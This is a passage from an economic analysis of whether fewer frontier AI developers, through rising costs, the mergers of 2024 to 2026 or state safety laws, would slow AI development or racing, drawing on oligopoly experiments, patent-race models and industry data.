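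Horstmann found no statistically reliable difference between three and four companies once he allowed for the different predictions for each group size. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) later changed that conclusion. Drawing on a review of earlier experiments and two new ones with 368 participants, it reports that cooperation fell when the number of companies rose from two to three, and again from three to four. This supports the view that each exit from a small field makes cooperation easier, not only the one that leaves two companies.

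More practice doesn't seem to help larger groups cooperate. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth extended an experiment to 1,200 rounds. Pairs gradually learned to cooperate, but no group of four cooperated permanently.

The number of companies may matter mainly because it changes what each gains by cheating. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* found that the number of companies had no direct effect on output or profit when the incentive to collude stayed the same. If that also applies to AI, losing a developer would help the rest agree to slow down only if it made cheating less attractive to them. A large enough increase in the prize could cancel the benefit.

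Communication can partly offset the difficulty of coordinating a larger group. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that letting participants talk raised profits in groups of every size tested, with the largest gains in medium-sized groups. The effect continued after participants could no longer talk. Explicit agreements among real companies don't require a very small field either. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that prosecuted cartels had six members on average, often of unequal size, though cartels that escaped detection may have been smaller. Five AI developers might therefore be able to agree to slow down without consolidating first if they could negotiate openly, though competition law may restrict that.

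The experiments are better evidence about whether smaller groups collude more than about how many AI developers could keep an agreement. Most participants were students, and experience may affect the results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes an earlier experiment in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three when they couldn't talk, but the difference wasn't statistically significant among managers.

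The participants also had dozens of chances to learn from and punish one another. An AI developer might get only a few before a rival gained a lasting lead. Standard theory predicts no cooperation in games like Horstmann's, which have a fixed number of rounds. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so players have no reason to cooperate then. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. His participants cooperated anyway, so real people may be more willing to hold back than the theory assumes. But the participants could see their profits rise within a round or two of cooperating. AI developers that slowed down would see the revenue they lost but might never know whether they had prevented a catastrophe.

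## The view that fewer developers move just as fast

When a frontier developer leaves the field, its chips and researchers are still available to others. If the remaining developers take on both, consolidation changes who does the research but not the amount. On this view, even a leader could leave without slowing the others, as long as its resources stayed in frontier AI and the remaining developers still had a reason to move quickly.

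### Where the chips and staff go

Chips are likely to stay in use because they cost little to run compared with their purchase price. If a tenant fails, the owner of a one-gigawatt data centre is better off renting it out for anything above its operating cost of about $0.9 billion a year than switching it off. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so if either closed, its cloud providers would look for new tenants. Other frontier developers would probably bid for much of that capacity, though some of it might go to businesses that run models but don't train them.

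Staff are harder to transfer. Researchers who change employers know which approaches failed at their old company, which could save the new one months of experiments. But some would start their own companies or leave the field, and teams that worked well together might split up.

Suppose four equal developers share a fixed stock of chips. Two of them leave, and the other two take over their chips. Each survivor can now run a training job twice as large. If computing grows fourfold a year, each would otherwise have had to wait

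log(2)/log(4) = 0.5 years

for a job of that size, so consolidation brings it forward by six months. The table applies the same formula to Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity at the end of 2025.

| What happens to the chips | Increase in the largest developer's computing | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| The other four American developers share SpaceXAI's chips in proportion to their own | 11% | 4 weeks |
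| OpenAI takes all of SpaceXAI's chips | 35% | 11 weeks |
| OpenAI takes all of Meta's chips | 57% | 17 weeks |
| Two of four equal developers take the others' chips | 100% | 26 weeks |
| All five American developers pool their chips | 252% | 47 weeks |

These figures assume that a developer can use another's chips as easily as its own. It might have to rewrite software for a different type of chip, and a training job spread over distant data centres loses time moving data between them. The figures also assume that the remaining developers keep dividing their computing between research, safety and customers as before. Some of the new capacity would have to serve the departed developers' customers, but if computing and customers both doubled, so would the computing left for research. But in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the remaining developers would move some of that research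 computing to safety.

The most doubtful assumption is that computing would keep growing fourfold a year after half the developers have gone. The six-month gain happens only once. If the two remaining developers felt less pressure and expanded their computing only threefold a year, the gain would be gone after about two years and five months, and they would then fall behind where four developers would have been.

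### What patent races predict

A larger training run is useful, but four developers may try more ideas than two. Economists have studied this trade-off in models of patent races, in which several firms compete to make the same discovery and only the first earns anything.

In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, n identical firms each make one upfront investment, x. This gives each firm a constant chance per month, h(x), of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. The firms' chances are independent, so they add up, and the expected wait for the first discovery is

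1/[n × h(x)].

A firm with more rivals invests less because it is less likely to win. But Loury found that adding a firm still makes the first discovery come sooner, because the extra firm's contribution outweighs the reduction in its rivals' investment.

*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) instead has each firm spend x every month until one of them makes the discovery. An extra rival still reduces a firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens how long the firm expects to keep paying. Each firm therefore spends more per month when it has more rivals, the opposite of Loury's result.

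The table gives an example of both models. It assumes that firms value future earnings as highly as present ones and that doubling the chance of a discovery costs four times as much. It sets the expected wait with four firms at 12 months.

| Number of firms | Upfront cost: spending per firm | Upfront cost: expected wait | Running cost: monthly spending per firm | Running cost: expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
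| Two | 133% of the four-firm level | 20.8 months | 60% of the four-firm level | 30.9 months |
| Three | 119% | 14.7 months | 87% | 17.1 months |
| Four | 100% | 12 months | 100% | 12 months |

Frontier developers have both upfront and running costs. Anthropic's long-term computing contracts resemble Loury's upfront investment, while salaries and computing bought at short notice are closer to Lee and Wilde's running cost. Both models predict that the first success comes later when there are fewer firms, which counts against the view that consolidation leaves the pace unchanged. *A differential game analysis of R&D in oligopoly with differentiated goods* (2019) uses a more recent model of competing firms and finds, as Loury did, that adding firms reduces each firm's research spending but increases the industry's total.

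In these models, however, a departing firm's resources don't go to the remaining firms. In the upfront-cost example, two firms together invest a third less than four firms do. If the two also spent everything the other two would have spent, the result would depend on how efficiently a single firm can use a larger budget.

| Effect of doubling one firm's research spending | Expected wait with four firms | Expected wait with two firms and the same total spending |
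|---|---|---|
| Its chance of a discovery rises 1.4-fold | 12 months | 17 months |
| Its chance doubles | 12 months | 12 months |
| Its chance rises 2.8-fold | 12 months | 8.5 months |

The first row uses the same cost assumption as the patent-race example, so discovery would take five months longer even if the surviving developers took over all the chips and staff. In the second row, consolidation does not change how long discovery takes. The third row might apply if an important capability appeared only in very large training runs, which two developers could afford sooner than four could.

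Nobody has measured which row fits frontier AI. Loury allowed for the possibility that very small research efforts achieve disproportionately little. In that case, if firms keep entering until none expects a profit, each ends up smaller than the size that gives the greatest chance of success per dollar of research. Merging a few of them could speed up discovery, although Lee and Wilde showed that this result, too, depends on treating research as an upfront cost. A developer as small as Z.ai might well be below the most efficient size, but this seems less likely for one as large as Anthropic.

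Whether the firms' chances of success are independent matters as much as how large those chances are. If all four developers are trying the same approach, it will probably work for all of them or for none, so losing two barely lowers the chance that anyone succeeds. Each departure matters more if they are trying different approaches, because the remaining developers can't easily replace the one that was lost. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, possibly because they had already been working on similar ideas. But they also knew by then that the approach worked, so their speed doesn't show how long they would have taken without OpenAI.

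### How much competition a leader needs

Even with the same resources, a developer might work less hard without rivals. Kenneth Arrow gave the classic reason in 1962. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) explains it in a survey of research on competition and innovation. Suppose a monopolist's current AI model earns $10 billion a year, and a better one that made it obsolete would earn $16 billion. The monopolist would gain only $6 billion a year by developing the better model, because it would lose the old one's profits. A newcomer with no profits to lose would gain the full $16 billion a year.

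That argument assumes nobody else can develop the better model. If a rival might, the monopolist has its existing profits to protect. Suppose whichever company develops an improvement keeps exclusive rights to it, and the old model would still compete with the new one. If the monopolist wins, it continues to earn $10 billion a year. If the newcomer wins, each company earns $4 billion. The monopolist would therefore pay up to $6 billion a year to win, and the newcomer only $4 billion. One credible rival could thus keep a leader moving quickly. Gilbert, who developed this argument with David Newbery in 1982, cautions that it holds only if the company that spends the most is almost certain to win. When discovery depends on luck, the established company may again spend less than its challengers.

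Rivals that are far behind may not affect the leader at all. Doraszelski (2003) calls models like Loury's "memoryless" because a firm's past research doesn't affect its current chance of success. Gilbert describes other models, in which knowledge accumulates and the first firm to accumulate enough is certain to win. Once a firm is far enough ahead in such a race, it can keep its lead whatever the others do, so they may as well give up. Adding or removing distant followers doesn't change its pace. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a follower whose chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's drops out unless it can jump ahead.

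If these models describe frontier AI, higher costs could remove many small developers without slowing the leaders. But in some of Doraszelski's own simulations, a leader relies on what it already knows and cuts its spending while a follower spends more to catch up, so losing the follower could slow progress. Close followers in AI can also put pressure on leaders by taking customers without winning the race, which can't happen in a contest with a single prize.

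AI is easy to copy, which gives the view more support. Gilbert concludes that competition usually strengthens the incentive to innovate when an inventor has exclusive rights to a discovery, but usually weakens it when others can independently develop and use the same thing. Frontier developers are closer to the second situation, since rivals often match a new capability within months. If there were fewer developers, each could expect to earn more from a discovery, which might offset the loss of competitive pressure.

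Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, looked for the balance between these effects in data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition by profit margins, since strong competition forces prices down towards costs. They found an inverted U, with innovation highest at a moderate level of competition and lower on either side.

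Aghion and colleagues found that innovation peaked at a profit margin of about 5%, close to the middle of their data. Their preferred estimate implies about 36% fewer citation-weighted patents than at the peak when the margin is 10% and competition is weaker, and about 10% fewer when the margin is 3% and competition is stronger. Innovation might also have affected competition, for example by giving a successful company a temporary monopoly. To separate cause from effect, they used privatisations, the European single market and investigations by competition authorities, all of which changed competition for reasons that had little to do with innovation, and the curve kept its shape. The shape was also similar when they replaced patents with research spending, but that sample was much smaller and the result wasn't statistically significant.

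Their explanation depends on how close the rivals are. Each industry in their model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. When they are level, stronger competition leaves both with little profit, so each has more to gain by getting ahead. When one is behind, stronger competition reduces what it would earn after catching up, so it does less research. Suppose a leader's profit is 1 and a follower that does no research still catches up by copying at a rate of 0.5 steps a year. Moving from the weakest to the strongest competition then raises each level firm's research rate from 0.62 to 1.00 steps a year but lowers a follower's from 0.50 to 0.30.

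In the data, industries whose firms were closely matched innovated more than other industries at every level of competition. This suggests that two developers could keep up the pace if they stayed closely matched. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, would be such a pair. Consolidation that left one developer far ahead of the rest would be more likely to slow progress at the frontier.

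The inverted U can't show which side of the peak frontier AI is on. It relates innovation to profit margins, and the number of companies can fall without margins rising. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 largely because it was spending heavily on future growth, which is different from having to sell at cost. Its negative margin therefore doesn't show that it is at the most competitive end of the curve, where less competition would mean more innovation.

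### An experiment with two racers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe rival.

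A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

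The analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants, from the second round onward.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A participant's choice in a separate gambling task also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often than the 60% and 90% groups.

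The clearest other pattern was that players copied each other. The odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe, controlling for the players' positions and the participant's own last choice.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% in one analysis (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). The increase was 27% and not statistically significant (p = 0.113) without an adjustment for each participant's first choice. After a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. Falling behind may encourage risk-taking, but this experiment gives much better evidence that people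 respond to a rival's last move.

Two rivals were enough to produce a race in the experiment. Participants chose the faster option 58% of the time, advancing about 1.29 steps a round when they could have advanced 1 step safely. But every race had two players, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a third would have made them faster. Real developers might also be more careful than the participants, because an AI catastrophe could harm both developers, while the setback in the experiment harmed only the winner who had taken the risk.

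### A rival abroad

Higher costs in the United States could leave only one or two American developers, but they might still hurry to stay ahead of China, since consolidation in the United States wouldn't remove Chinese developers.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity (how much it minds losing). A foreign rival could cancel the benefit of consolidation in this model. Suppose the two best American developers have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the best Chinese developer has 0.7. With an enmity of 0.5, the American leader chooses a safety level of 20%. If the second American developer leaves, the leader's lead doubles to 0.2 and it chooses 40%. But if losing to a Chinese developer would be twice as bad as losing to an American one, enmity rises to 1 and the leader stays at 20%.

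Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the most extreme consolidation, in which a single project does all Western development of artificial general intelligence. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects this to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could have restrained separate projects without merging them. Competition can also improve safety when developers examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or win customers who can recognise a safer product.

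The effect on a race with China could go either way. Pooling Western compute might speed up development and lengthen the lead over China, which would give the combined project time to slow down later, when AI becomes most dangerous. By the same calculation as before, pooling the five American developers' chips would bring the next training jobs forward by about 11 months. If that produced an equal gain in capability and China didn't respond, the average American lead would grow from seven months to about a year and a half.

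China might respond by pooling its own chips. If it merged four equal developers whose computing power was also growing fourfold a year, its largest developer would gain a year and the American lead would shrink to about six months. Both countries would then be moving faster than before, with no extra time to slow down. Forethought also notes that an American merger might provoke China to steal the project's models or obstruct its chip supply, for example by blockading Taiwan.

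Other effects would slow the merged project. It would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could reduce innovation. Forethought doesn't know whether these losses would outweigh the gain from pooled compute. Even a large lead might not result in a pause, because it would be politically difficult to stop a project that the government had created to beat China. Such a project is a real possibility, since a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

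Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. It is very uncertain about this, and it doesn't estimate how much faster or slower development would be. Its analysis also applies less directly to higher costs, which might leave two or three companies that don't pool their chips or involve the government. China would also have less reason to respond to a California AI company going bankrupt than to a national AGI project.

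The pressure a foreign rival puts on American developers depends partly on whether it is racing them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They want the United States to improve AI safety, both on its own and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. But American developers act on what they expect China to do, so if they and their government believe China is racing, one surviving American developer could move just as fast as five.

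## Whether higher costs have pushed AI developers out

The cost of training frontier models has led several start-ups to stop developing them, mostly in 2024 and early 2025. Others have started since, and none of the five American developers with the most computing capacity has stopped making models. The companies that blamed costs for their exit meant the cost of keeping up with the leading developers, which no government had imposed.

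### Start-ups that stopped training frontier models

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and in March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection had chips, money and a competitive model but little revenue, because its chatbot, Pi, was free. Weak sales and a good offer explain its exit better than cost does, although cheaper training would have given it more time to find paying customers.

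Cost was a clearer factor at Adept, which had raised about $415 million and was building AI agents that operate other software. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and several of his colleagues, and licensed the company's technology. Adept said that continuing to train its own general models would have meant spending much of its time raising money for them.

Two months later Google hired the founders of Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. That October the interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive for even a very large start-up. Character.AI began building on models that others had published. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, made a similar change in early 2025, and Lee argued that only large technology companies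 could afford to keep training the biggest models.

Good open models gave both companies an alternative to training their own. The falling cost of catching up therefore lets new developers enter the field, but it also makes it harder for existing ones to justify their training budgets.

Managers have a reason to blame costs, since doing so is less embarrassing than admitting that a product sold badly. High costs and poor sales are also hard to separate, because a developer runs out of money when it spends more than customers and investors provide. But if cost did drive out Adept, Character.AI and 01.AI, it was mainly the kind of cost Sutton described, which leading developers raise by spending more.

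### The mergers of 2026

The largest deal of 2026 changed the owner of a frontier developer but did not remove the developer. SpaceX bought xAI in February, ahead of an expected public share sale, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026). *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who controlled both companies, wanted to build data centres in space. *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) instead attributes the deal to xAI's billions of dollars of debt, low revenue and well-funded rivals. An independent company in that position might have had to shut down or sell its chips.

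SpaceX's purchase of xAI left the number of independent frontier developers unchanged, because SpaceX wasn't one. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) presented the deal as strengthening a rival to those two companies. SpaceXAI still makes models, but *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that SpaceX has since leased all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's data centres, to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. The site has more than 200,000 AI chips. If each is equivalent to about one H100, that is around a third of the capacity Epoch AI estimated for SpaceXAI in December 2025.

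In September Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, signed a merger agreement that still needed regulators' approval (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026). The deal was reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, 2026). Cohere's annual recurring revenue is $240 million and Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue was less than €1 million, according to a Chinese financial news report (中财网, *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场*, 2026). Aleph Alpha had already given up frontier models to sell software that fits AI into customers' systems, so the merger does not reduce the number of frontier developers.

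Regulation may even have helped motivate this merger. The two companies said that more and more businesses want AI that runs on their own equipment and meets local rules. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, will invest €500 million and provide computing capacity.

In October, Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection AI, an American start-up that makes open models, or to increase its stake in it, according to *Nvidia may be negotiating the full acquisition of start-up Reflection AI* (Kitson, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. If Nvidia did buy it, high costs wouldn't be the only plausible reason, since Nvidia sells chips and benefits when more people have models to run on them.

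### The developers that joined

xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the French company Mistral all started in 2023, and all were still making models in 2026. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within months. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and raised $2 billion before it had a product.

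Investors kept funding AI companies in late 2026. Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to 中财网. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion in December for Discovery Loop, a 43-person company that aims to speed up science with AI.

Raising a billion dollars doesn't put a company at the frontier. Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion, which Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in about 11 days at its third-quarter rate. Newcomers may have the best chance of lasting if they follow the leaders cheaply. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that the number of developers of open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number that keep their models closed.

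| Date | Change | Most likely cause | Frontier developers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft hires most of Inflection's staff | Weak sales and a good offer | One |
| June 2024 | Amazon hires Adept's chief executive and others | Cost of training | One, on a generous count |
| August 2024 | Google hires Character.AI's founders | Cost of training and a good offer | One, on a generous count |
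| Early 2025 | 01.AI stops training its largest models | Cost of training | One, on a generous count |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | Debt and weak sales, or plans for space | None |
| September 2026 | Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge | Weak sales at Aleph Alpha | None |

The leading developers competed as closely as ever. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, counted four frontier releases in one week around the start of September, including new flagship models from OpenAI and Google.

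The record partly supports each side's predictions. Higher costs pushed out small developers but not the leaders, as critics of regulation and of monopoly would expect. But the field didn't narrow, because others were willing to pay to enter. The record can't show how many more developers there would have been if training had stayed cheap.

### The memory shortage

The sharp rise in memory prices in 2026 provides a rough test of how a sudden cost increase affects the field. AI chips need fast memory, and the servers around them need the ordinary memory also found in phones and laptops. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that the contract price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of memory, grew by 369% in a year while shipments grew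 by about 4%, which implies that the average price was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier.

The increase for AI developers was smaller. Revenue from high-bandwidth memory, the type attached to AI chips, nearly doubled, so its price can't have risen 4.5-fold unless shipments fell sharply. Ferreira reported in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (2026) that manufacturers of AI servers raised their prices by up to 45%, in some cases months after customers had signed contracts. Financial firms paid anyway because they considered the computing worth the price.

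A developer that had to pay 45% more for all its computing and couldn't increase its budget would fall about 14 weeks behind its plan, if its computing had been growing fourfold a year. That is close to a worst case, because most developers already own chips or rent them under contracts signed at earlier prices.

Makers and buyers of consumer electronics suffered most. TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. Samsung made record profits thanks to its memory chips, but its mobile and network division lost money.

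Shortages may have hurt small AI companies more than prices have. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that start-ups reselling computing rented from cloud companies were finding it harder to get enough capacity, and that some had begun to buy their own chips. A report by Anthropic's Claude, published by Hetzscholdt in *Demand destruction is now measurable* (2026), says that long-term agreements with 14 customers cover more than half of what the memory maker SK hynix can produce in 2027 and 2028. It adds that suppliers increasingly ask for prepayment. Established companies with plenty of cash can accept such terms more easily than start-ups can.

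Other companies had more capacity than they needed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported in December that brokers had seen AI start-ups trying to rent out spare servers. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one well-known start-up was reselling capacity even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month, and that prices for multi-year rentals were sliding. Computing might therefore have been getting cheaper at the end of 2026 for a small developer that rented its chips, while one that bought new servers was still paying more.

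### What the scenario study says about entrants

Satoshi Matsuoka, who works at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, estimates how large a disadvantage newcomers face. Each time a model produces a piece of text, the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, so Matsuoka measures the cost of running models in dollars per petabyte of data read:

cost per petabyte = (equipment + power + operations, per hour) / (petabytes read per hour).

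Someone who buys a chip today has to count all three costs, but the owner of an old, fully written-off chip can ignore the first because it is sunk. The hourly figures below follow from Matsuoka's assumptions and his results for 2026.

| | Newcomer buying Nvidia's GB300 | Owner of written-off H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, per hour | $2.36 | $0 |
| Power and operations, per hour | $0.40 | $0.32 |
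| Petabytes read per hour | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Cost per petabyte | $0.174 | $0.054 |

The newcomer pays 3.2 times as much. An established owner could set a price between the two costs and make a profit while the newcomer lost money. Matsuoka expects the gap to narrow to about 1.9 times in 2027, when better chips arrive, then widen to between three and four times as the owners finish writing off newer chips. In this forecast, the established owners as a group keep their advantage throughout, but which of them hold it changes depending on when each bought its chips.

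However, much of this gap has little to do with the memory shortage. Matsuoka's figures imply a price of about $55,000 for the new chip. If the chip cost a third less, the newcomer would still pay 2.3 times as much as the owner of old H100s. The gap exists mainly because the owner has already paid for its equipment. A new airline would face the same disadvantage against one that already owned its planes.

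Matsuoka's "entrant" is also anyone who has to buy computing capacity at current prices, even if they are not new to AI. OpenAI is an entrant with respect to the new data centres it is equipping, while Meta is an established owner even though it has only just started renting out chips. A start-up that trains its models on someone else's old H100s is neither an entrant nor an established owner. Its costs depend on how much of the saving the owner passes on, which may not be much during a shortage.

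Matsuoka's most discouraging estimate for newcomers is for a company that designs its own chips and puts them in a new data centre. He gives it a 25% chance of success, a 34% chance of a mediocre result and a 41% chance of a loss. He thinks the company could reduce the chance of a loss to about 24% by investing in stages. These are one researcher's judgements about an investment in computing capacity, so they don't show how many model developers the shortage will push out.

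For model developers, Matsuoka's forecast of training costs matters more. He expects the cost of a frontier training run to rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion if memory prices return to normal from 2028, or $38 billion if they don't. Over the same period, he expects the cost of matching the previous generation to fall towards $5 million. The starting figure seems high, since the most expensive run that Epoch AI could estimate up to July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions. But if the trend is right, even a permanent memory shortage would hardly affect developers who match the previous generation, though it would roughly double the leaders' costs.

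The scenario in which Matsuoka expects a major laboratory to merge or need rescuing is a crash, to which he gives a 25% chance. The cause would be demand growing too slowly to pay for all the capacity that companies have ordered, rather than expensive memory. Costs that developers committed to in good times would then push them out when revenue fell short of expectations.

### How fast the leaders moved during the shortage

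OpenAI's models improved unusually quickly while memory prices were rising. The evidence is the company's pretraining loss figures, which its chief scientist, Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen before.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

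Other measures don't show such a sharp change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site, says that two indexes of overall capability show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes the difference to variation in how well models use the extra text they generate while working on a problem. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

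The jump also has explanations unrelated to price. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then applied two years of delayed research at once. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits gw's explanation. He adds that OpenAI's test sample was small and that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, though he doubts it.

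Some of the acceleration started before memory became expensive. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed the change to reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch AI's general index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025.

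So the leaders kept their pace, or increased it, during the largest rise in memory prices on record. This does not show that costs have no effect on them, for several reasons. First, AI companies' own fast-growing demand for computing caused much of the shortage, so rapid progress and high prices would have appeared together even if high prices slowed everyone down. A tax or an audit requirement would raise costs without that surge in demand.

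It is also too early for a fair test. A model released in March 2026 ran on chips that its developer had ordered well before, at older prices. Any effect on training would appear later, as contracts expire and developers pay current prices for new servers.

AI was meanwhile speeding up AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's study of Anthropic that this effect was already much larger than he had expected. This speedup could hide a slowdown caused by higher prices. If more expensive computing had delayed OpenAI, and therefore its models, by 14 weeks, their loss would have been about 0.04 higher than otherwise. The total improvement from February to November was about 0.12, and nobody could tell from the curve whether it would have been 0.16 with cheap memory.

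### Who pays for new safety laws

Recent American safety laws place their heaviest duties on developers that can easily afford them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with companies under the same control, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only the large ones must also publish a full safety framework and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

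New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, but likewise only for large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

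| Law | Heaviest duty | Who has to comply with it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework and risk summaries | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Large frontier developers |

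These thresholds weaken the claim that safety rules favour the leaders. Cohere, with recurring revenue of $240 million, would be exempt from the heaviest duties in California and New York. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used an estimated one-seventeenth of the computation that would bring a model under California's law. If compliance cost a large developer $10 million a year, a company just above the revenue threshold would pay 2% of its revenue, and a company just below it would pay nothing.

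A revenue threshold also exempts some developers that a spending threshold would cover. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It would have covered a start-up that had spent that much of its investors' money but had no customers. The final version exempts such a start-up until its revenue reaches the threshold.

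In California, at least, a small developer would lose this protection and take on the full set of duties as soon as a rich company like Amazon bought it, because the law counts the revenue of the whole corporate group. That gives small developers a slight reason to stay independent, which is the opposite of what opponents of these laws fear.

Small developers below the thresholds could still face these costs, because legislatures can lower the thresholds later and business customers may demand the same audit even when the law doesn't. The laws are also too new for their effect on the number of developers to be known. California's had been in force for less than a year by December 2026, and nobody will have to pay for an Illinois audit before 2028.

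### Lawsuits have no size threshold

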